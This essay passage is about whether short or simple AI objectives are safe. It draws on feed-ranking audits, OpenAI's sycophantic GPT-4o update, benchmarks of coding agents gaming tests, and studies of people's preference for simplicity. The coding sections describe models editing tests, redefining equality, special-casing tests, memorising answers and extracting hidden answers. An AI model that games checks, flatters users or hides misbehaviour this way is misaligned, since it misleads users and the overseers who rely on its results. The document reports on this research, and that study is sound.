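Social media companies commonly use AI to predict which posts each user will engage with, for instance by replying, sharing or watching a video, and they choose what to show based on those predictions. The objective, "maximise engagement", is two words long, and engagement is easy to measure.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined the effects of this kind of ranking on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. The second set came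 only from accounts the user had chosen to follow, so the comparison shows what the ranking did beyond reflecting those choices.

The figures below show how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings of the most recent tweets varied.

| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
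| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Political one-sidedness | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about the other political side | -0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, political tweets | -0.18 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to proxies. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But users barely preferred the ranked tweets to the most recent ones overall, and they liked the ranked political tweets less. The company increased engagement partly by showing people things they said they didn't want.

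The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also doesn't show that the ranking had a lasting effect on anyone's attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested for such an effect by randomly assigning active American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the ranked feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative, while moving people off it had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly affected how hostile people felt towards the other political side. People will disagree about whether the shift in opinions is harmful, but it was a side effect that engagement doesn't measure.

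These results are not evidence against simple objectives, because Twitter's ranking in April 2023 combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Although the audit was not a test of simplicity, the alternative that did better in it, showing the newest tweets first, was much simpler.

In another experiment, by contrast, the objective with more terms did better. Northwestern University (2026) describes a comparison of three feeds over two months and about 20 million posts. One ranked posts by engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third pushed down people who post constantly and posts that were likely to be toxic, while favouring constructive discussion. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform. However, its designers had chosen its terms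 to reduce that exposure, the same outcome they then measured.

Asking people what they want isn't a complete solution either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much that person said they wanted them, the result was less angry and less one-sided, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The new proxy avoided some of the old one's faults, but it may have added another by showing readers mostly tweets they agree with.

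### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

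The model's reward was already complicated. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether it follows the company's written guidance. The update added another signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

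An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and thumbs-up ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If the main signal has only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. The model now learns to flatter, even though neither signal has changed and each may still be useful.

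OpenAI's explanation is plausible but not certain. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account described the conclusions as an early assessment and listed other changes in the same update, including changes to memory and to how recent the training data were. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed only the new signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

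The episode is still a clear counterexample to the idea that adding terms to a reward makes it safer. OpenAI continues to think more comprehensive signals produce better models, and that may be true on average. But each new signal brings its own errors and reduces the weight of the existing signals.

The checks before the release failed for a related reason. A check is much more useful when its errors differ from those of the objective. OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI judges these user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured the approval that the model had just learned to win. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

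### Coding agents that game their tests

People who use AI to write software often check the result with tests, which are small programs that compare the software's output with the right answer. "Pass the tests" is a very short objective and easy to measure, but it is a proxy, because code can pass every test without doing what the user asked for.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models take advantage of this. They took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For one counting problem, the correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the instructions when these conflicted with the tests, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating.

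The models date from 2025, and more capable ones have since been released. GPT-5, the most capable of those tested, passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects when a single expected answer was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On small, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests after the researchers told them not to. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true, or wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

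Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions, with these results on tasks whose tests contradicted each other:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, small problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, small problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human, software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human, software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |
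| Several attempts instead of one, software projects | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The instructions provide a small natural test of whether their length affects cheating. The loosest version asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests. The next version was shorter because it left out the request to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest version was the longest, and it told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. This helped because it gave the model an acceptable alternative to cheating, which took a few more words to describe.

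Restricting the models' access to the tests also reduced cheating. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them preserved their ordinary performance. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but it couldn't stop a model from writing code to fit a particular test.

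These rates come from tasks that can't be done honestly, so they don't show how often models cheat on tasks that can. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 such tasks, from a program that reads a simple data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, an average of about 59 per task. Hidden tests combined those features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and searching separately, while a hidden test might require both at once.

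The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew with the size of the program. Among tasks that took fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. Among those that took more than 25,000, one program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one, a gap of 100 points. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of memorised answers to the visible tests.

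Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too broad. An agent that honestly tries to build a database may get each feature right but fail to make the features work together, as an inexperienced programmer might. That would explain why weaker models had larger gaps, whereas in ImpossibleBench the more capable models generally cheated more. The memorised compiler is clearly a case of gaming the tests, but the average gap mixes such cases with ordinary incompetence. Size is also only a rough guide, since it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the results.

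Cheating has also made models' abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

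METR estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and METR doesn't regard either figure as a sound measurement.

### Short objectives that do no harm

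A chess program has one of the shortest objectives in AI, to win, and developers optimise the program extremely hard for it. The program can beat any human player and has never hurt anyone in pursuit of a win. This is because the rules define winning completely and because the program can only choose legal moves, so it cannot distract its opponent or tamper with the clock.

The racing boat that spun in circles collecting powerups shows that the second reason can be enough by itself. The system had the wrong objective and exploited the error thoroughly, but it could only steer a boat in a game. The only harm was a lost race, and the designers learned from it. Removing options can even make a flawed proxy safe in the strict mathematical sense, if the proxy ranks the remaining options correctly.

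Suppose a coding agent is given the chess program's objective and can edit the file that stores the position of the pieces. The objective is still "win", but the agent can now pursue it by removing the opponent's queen from the board. The coding models that edited their tests did much the same thing. So a good record in chess is evidence about systems that can only play chess, and it shouldn't give anyone much confidence that the same objective is safe elsewhere.

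Complicated rewards also fail, and the GPT-4o update is the clearest example. Twitter's ranking is a weaker example because the ten kinds of engagement it used all measured roughly the same thing.

### What the record can show

Published cases can't supply the two failure rates needed for a likelihood ratio, because people write about failures much more often than about systems that worked, and some failures are much easier to find than others.

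Suppose there are 1,000 systems with short objectives and 1,000 with long ones, and 50 in each group fail. When the objective is short and measurable, people can often see that a system has a high score but hasn't done the job, so they might report 40 of the 50 failures. When the objective is long, they may not be able to tell whether anything went wrong, so they might report only 10. The public record would then contain four times as many failures with short objectives, even though the two groups failed equally often. Researchers have a similar problem with designs on paper, where the ones that are easiest to analyse have the longest lists of known flaws.

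Safety research has also made the opposite mistake of studying only successes. Leveson and colleagues criticise studies that tried to explain safety by looking at organisations with excellent records, such as air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers. A practice common in safe organisations may be just as common in dangerous ones, and researchers cannot find out by studying only the safe ones. Similarly, a collection of only the successes of short objectives would be a list of board games, and it would not show whether short objectives make AI systems safer.

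Failures that a system hides don't enter the record. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. An agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

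Even a complete record would be hard to interpret, because short objectives tend to come with other features that affect safety. Companies choose engagement, test results and wins as objectives because computers can count them. A system can then make millions of attempts and receive a score for each, so it can optimise the proxy much harder than it could with only occasional human judgement. Companies also tend to give agents more freedom when a number seems to show that they are doing well. If such a system fails, the cause could be the short objective, the ease of measurement, the heavy optimisation or the extra freedom.

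Researchers could separate these causes by giving the same model, with the same powers and amount of training, objectives that differ only in length, but such comparisons are rare. Baines and colleagues came fairly close with an experiment that set a profit motive against a seven-clause charter. However, they measured which motive a model kept, and neither choice could do any harm because the trading voyage was fictional.

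## Evidence that the preference for simplicity is a matter of taste

If the record of real systems can't show that simple objectives are safer, some people may trust them as a matter of taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher W. V. Quine, who defended Ockham's razor, spoke of a taste for "desert landscapes". Someone with that taste might favour a one-line objective even if such objectives were no safer than long ones. Psychologists have tested whether people prefer simple explanations when simplicity gives them no information, and philosophers have asked where scientists' sense of beauty comes from.

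### Choosing the simpler diagnosis

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine being a doctor on a planet of 750 aliens. One alien has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Given no other information, 96% of the students found Tritchet's syndrome a more satisfying explanation than Morad's disease and a Humel infection together. That preference is reasonable if all three diseases are about equally rare.

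Lombrozo then told 144 other students how common each disease was. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 250 and 220 had the other two. If those two occur independently, about 73 of the 750 aliens have both (250 × 220 ÷ 750), so the two-disease explanation is about one and a half times as probable. But 61% of the students chose the single disease. Even when two diseases were ten times as probable, more than a third did. Across all the versions, the students' choices implied that the two-disease explanation had to be roughly four times as probable before they favoured the two explanations equally. Most of them could do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a similar problem afterwards.

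The preference also seemed to distort what people remembered. In a third experiment, students watched a presentation showing which of 75 aliens had each disease. About 7% had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the two-disease explanation was twice as probable as the single-disease one, students who chose the two diseases estimated this share at 8% on average, while those who chose the single disease estimated 19%. Lombrozo argues that choosing the simple explanation caused the overestimate, because students overestimated only when that explanation was improbable, and only for the disease it involved.

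But the preference mostly disappeared when the probabilities were easy to compare. Lombrozo told another group that about 73 aliens had both diseases, and only 17% chose the single disease, down from 61%. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* (2020) likewise found that simplicity had little or no effect, probably because the researchers stated the joint probabilities. Nobody can give an engineer comparable figures for two AI designs, so a preference for simplicity could have more influence on the engineer's judgment.

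### A taste or a mistake

Some of the preference may come from a mistake in reasoning. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo told 291 adults about old clocks that ran slow and skipped hours. Fault A causes both problems, fault B causes only the slowness, and fault C causes only the skipping. They asked the adults to compare two explanations, "A, but not B or C" and "B and C, but not A".

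The first explanation is four times as probable as the second when each fault occurs in 20% of clocks, but only a quarter as probable when each occurs in 80%, because absent faults are then unusual and the first explanation requires two of them. On average, participants favoured the first explanation in both cases. They seem to have compared "A" with "B and C" and ignored the stated absence of the other faults, which is the confusion between agnosticism and atheism that Sober warns about. The bias shrank when the researchers made the absences matter more to the outcome.

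This mistake doesn't fully explain the preference for simplicity. Each fault always produced its effects, so learning that a clock had both problems shouldn't have changed how the two explanations compared. But people favoured the simpler one more strongly when explaining a broken clock than when guessing which faults a randomly chosen clock had. *Simplicity beyond probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) also concludes that simplicity affects people's judgements beyond its use as a clue to probability.

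*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people favour simplicity when it carries no information. Participants saw a cloud of red dots and two shapes, such as a single point and a line. In the first task, the dots were scattered around a spot on one of the shapes, and participants had to say which shape it was. The ideal strategy gives the point a small advantage, because most spots on the line would have put the dots somewhere else. In the second task, 201 new participants only had to say which shape was closer to the middle of the cloud, so that advantage should have disappeared.

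People still preferred simplicity in the second task, though less strongly. On a scale where 0 means no preference for simplicity and 1 is the ideal amount for the first task, people comparing a point with a line scored about 4.7 in the first task and 2.3 in the second. Neural networks trained on the second task scored close to 0. (This doesn't conflict with the simplicity bias of neural networks, which concerns the function a network learns.) Piasini and colleagues suggest that people weren't sure which part of each shape was closest and averaged over the possibilities. That habit helps with noisy data, but it didn't help in the second task.

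The preference for simplicity isn't universal, however. Improbable Research's *People's preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017) reports an experiment, using everyday examples from sources such as Reddit, in which people preferred complex explanations to simple ones. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference for simple ones was strong, modest or reversed depending on how the causes and effects were connected. People also tend to like explanations that are about as complex as the event being explained, according to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*. If that tendency extends to objectives, someone who thinks human values are intricate may distrust a short objective just because it looks too simple to capture them, and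 that distrust can also be a matter of taste.

### How scientists learn what is beautiful

Scientists may have better taste than students diagnosing aliens, because scientists have seen many theories succeed and fail. In *Scientists' Aesthetic Preferences Among Theories*, the philosopher James McAllister says they learn from this by a kind of induction. He says a scientific community gives each aesthetic feature a weight roughly proportional to the success of past theories that had it, then uses those weights to judge new theories. In the nineteenth century, for example, Lord Kelvin said he couldn't understand a thing until he could make a mechanical model of it. Later physicists succeeded with theories that nobody could picture as machinery, and mechanical models lost their appeal.

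If McAllister is right, taste can be partly reliable. *Reflecting on beauty* (2024) discusses the physicist Steven Weinberg's comparison with a racehorse. A trainer who calls a horse beautiful may be drawing on years of watching which horses win, without being able to explain the judgement. That judgement deserves some weight at the racetrack, but much less when a farmer wants a horse to pull a plough, because the trainer has never learned which horses are good at that.

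Taste can also mislead people within a field, because it lags behind developments in the field. McAllister argues that Copernicus's sun-centred theory attracted many astronomers because it was traditional. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system had let planets speed up and slow down along their circles, and Copernicus restored the ancient principle that heavenly bodies move in circles at constant speed. His theory predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's, and it wasn't clearly simpler. It used about 30 circles in all instead of about 80, but calculating one planet's position took only about six circles in Ptolemy's system, while Copernicus's method required the Earth's circles as well as the planet's.

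Kepler later found that the planets move in ellipses. Followers of both Aristotle and Copernicus thought this ugly, because their taste came from centuries of fairly successful astronomy with circles. McAllister thinks such a conflict between taste and evidence is what makes a scientific revolution. The theory that fits the evidence better looks strange at first, and people come to find it beautiful if it keeps working.

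This account explains changes in taste better than it explains a taste that persists, and people have praised simple theories since Aristotle. McAllister (1989) partly answers this objection in *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason* by arguing that people have kept the word "simplicity" but changed what they mean by it. Copernicus meant circular motion, while the physicist Ernst Mach meant doing without anything unobservable. In 1914 Einstein and Max Planck disagreed about whether the simplest physics would treat accelerated or unaccelerated motion as basic.

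### The record in physics

Physicists who trust beauty can cite some impressive successes. Paul Dirac recalled that Erwin Schrödinger found the central equation of quantum mechanics by looking for a beautiful generalisation of an earlier idea, without keeping close to the experiments. *Science, Art and Geometrical Imagination* (2009) notes that Dirac's own famous equation seemed to contradict the facts but became the foundation of modern field theory. When a measurement of how gravity bends light differed by a tenth from general relativity's prediction, Einstein thought this mattered little compared with how much the theory simplified physics, and the theory has held up.

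The same preference has also led scientists astray. John Dalton assumed that chemical compounds take the simplest possible proportions, so he gave water a formula that we would write as HO. Mach wanted to do without unobservable things, which made him one of the last notable physicists to doubt that atoms exist. Physicists also took for granted the conservation of parity, the principle that the mirror image of any physical process could also happen. A law that treats left and right alike is simpler than one that doesn't, but some radioactive decays violate parity. *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth* (Kelly and Genin, 2014) observes that Ockham's razor favoured parity so strongly that showing it to be false led to a Nobel Prize.

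The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in her 2018 book *Lost in Math* that a love of beauty is still misleading physicists. The review *Lost in Math?* (2019) says the book mainly criticizes three ideas: supersymmetry, which gives every known particle an undiscovered partner; naturalness, the expectation that a theory shouldn't need finely tuned numbers; and the multiverse. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, partly because ideals of beauty keep changing.

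The review replies that physicists who lack the evidence to choose between theories must use some other criterion. That is a good defence of using beauty to decide what to work on. But the review also accepts that judgements of beauty are fallible and have no secure connection with truth, which concedes much of Hossenfelder's point. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) defends naturalness, one of the three targets, but dismisses purely aesthetic arguments as too subjective to guide science.

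Fu makes a bolder defence in *Beauty Leads to Truth*, taking the title to mean that ugliness leads to falsehood and calling a theory ugly if it is inconsistent. This claim holds because an inconsistent theory can't be true, but it no longer supports a preference for simplicity. A theory in which nature distinguishes left from right is just as consistent as one in which it doesn't.

Counting famous cases can't settle whether the preference for simplicity is a matter of taste. Suppose physicists like elegant theories and so work on 90 elegant ones and 10 clumsy ones, and a tenth of each kind succeed. Nine of the ten successes will be elegant, which looks like strong evidence for elegance because hardly anyone remembers that 81 of the 90 failures were elegant too.

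McAllister's account suggests another bias. If people come to find successful theories beautiful, past successes will look beautiful even if nobody found them so when they were proposed. A fair test would need scientists' opinions from before the theories were tested, including opinions of those that failed.

### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers have disagreed about elegance for decades. In the 1970s Roger Schank, who studied how computers could understand stories, divided the field into "neats" and "scruffies". Neats wanted programs based on logic or another formal theory, so that people could prove what the programs would do. Scruffies, including Schank, combined whatever methods seemed to work. Marvin Minsky, another scruffy, thought that intelligence comes from a great variety of mechanisms and that looking for one perfect principle was a mistake.

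That dispute was about how to make machines intelligent, so even settling it clearly wouldn't show which designs are safe. Today's language models don't fit either side well, because their training programs are short but their networks are opaque.

The reasons people now give for trusting elegant agent designs are only partly a matter of taste. Hutter's comparison of AIXI with fractals and physical laws applies to agents an expectation formed in other subjects, and the commenter who found Solomonoff's method "really natural" was reporting a feeling. But the practical advantage that Everitt and colleagues see in a clear principle would also appeal to someone with no taste for elegance. On the other side, a scruffy temperament might make Yudkowsky's argument from the complexity of human values more appealing, but whether the argument is right depends on whether values really are that complex.

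None of the experiments described here tested alignment researchers, so they don't show whether those researchers prefer simple designs, or how strongly. The nearest evidence comes from other fields and concerns theories, not objectives for machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey of 25 Nobel laureates in economics, nearly all of whom said that simplicity was desirable in a theory, and interviews with 40 scientists, whose attitudes varied widely.

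If alignment researchers do have such a taste, there is reason to doubt that it is well trained. A racehorse trainer can learn from hundreds of races, but nobody has watched hundreds of very powerful agents, some with short objectives and some with long ones. Researchers who came to love elegance in mathematics or physics learned that it goes with good proofs and theories, which doesn't show that it goes with safe behavior in AI. Even a taste formed by working with today's AI could become outdated if capabilities grow quickly.

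### Telling taste from tracking

Explaining where a preference or belief comes from doesn't show that it is wrong, but can show that it isn't evidence. Suppose someone believes a bridge is unsafe because of a nightmare. If they would have had the same nightmare about a sound bridge, the nightmare has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an inspector should ignore it and examine the bridge, which may still be about to collapse. Similarly, if researchers would admire an elegant design just as much whether or not it was safe, their admiration isn't evidence that the design is safe. It might still be safe, and arguments for it that don't rest on admiration are unaffected.

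The question is therefore whether researchers' preference tracks safety, meaning that it responds to whatever makes designs safe. They could find out with tests like these, using small systems in simulators:

| Test | Result if the preference is only taste | Result if it tracks safety |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers rate designs for elegance before anyone runs them, and compare the ratings with the harm that equally capable systems then do | Ratings don't predict harm | Designs with higher ratings do less harm |
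| Researchers rate the same design written in a compact notation and in a long one | The compact version gets a higher rating | Both versions get the same rating |
| Researchers see good evidence that simple designs do worse at some task | They go on preferring simple designs for that task | They switch to the complex ones |
| People who have seen many designs succeed and fail compete with newcomers to predict the results | Both groups do equally badly | The experienced group does better |

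The first test matters most because it measures the connection with safety directly. The others could give misleading results. For instance, people might change their minds when they see new evidence, as in the third test, even if they had no good reason for their original preference.

A preference for simplicity can also be partly a matter of taste and partly a response to evidence. The students in Lombrozo's study chose the single disease less often as it became less probable, so they were responding to the figures, but they gave it a fourfold advantage that the figures didn't support. If an alignment researcher had a bias of the same size and judged a simple design twice as likely to be safe as a complex one, the evidence would favour the complex one by two to one.
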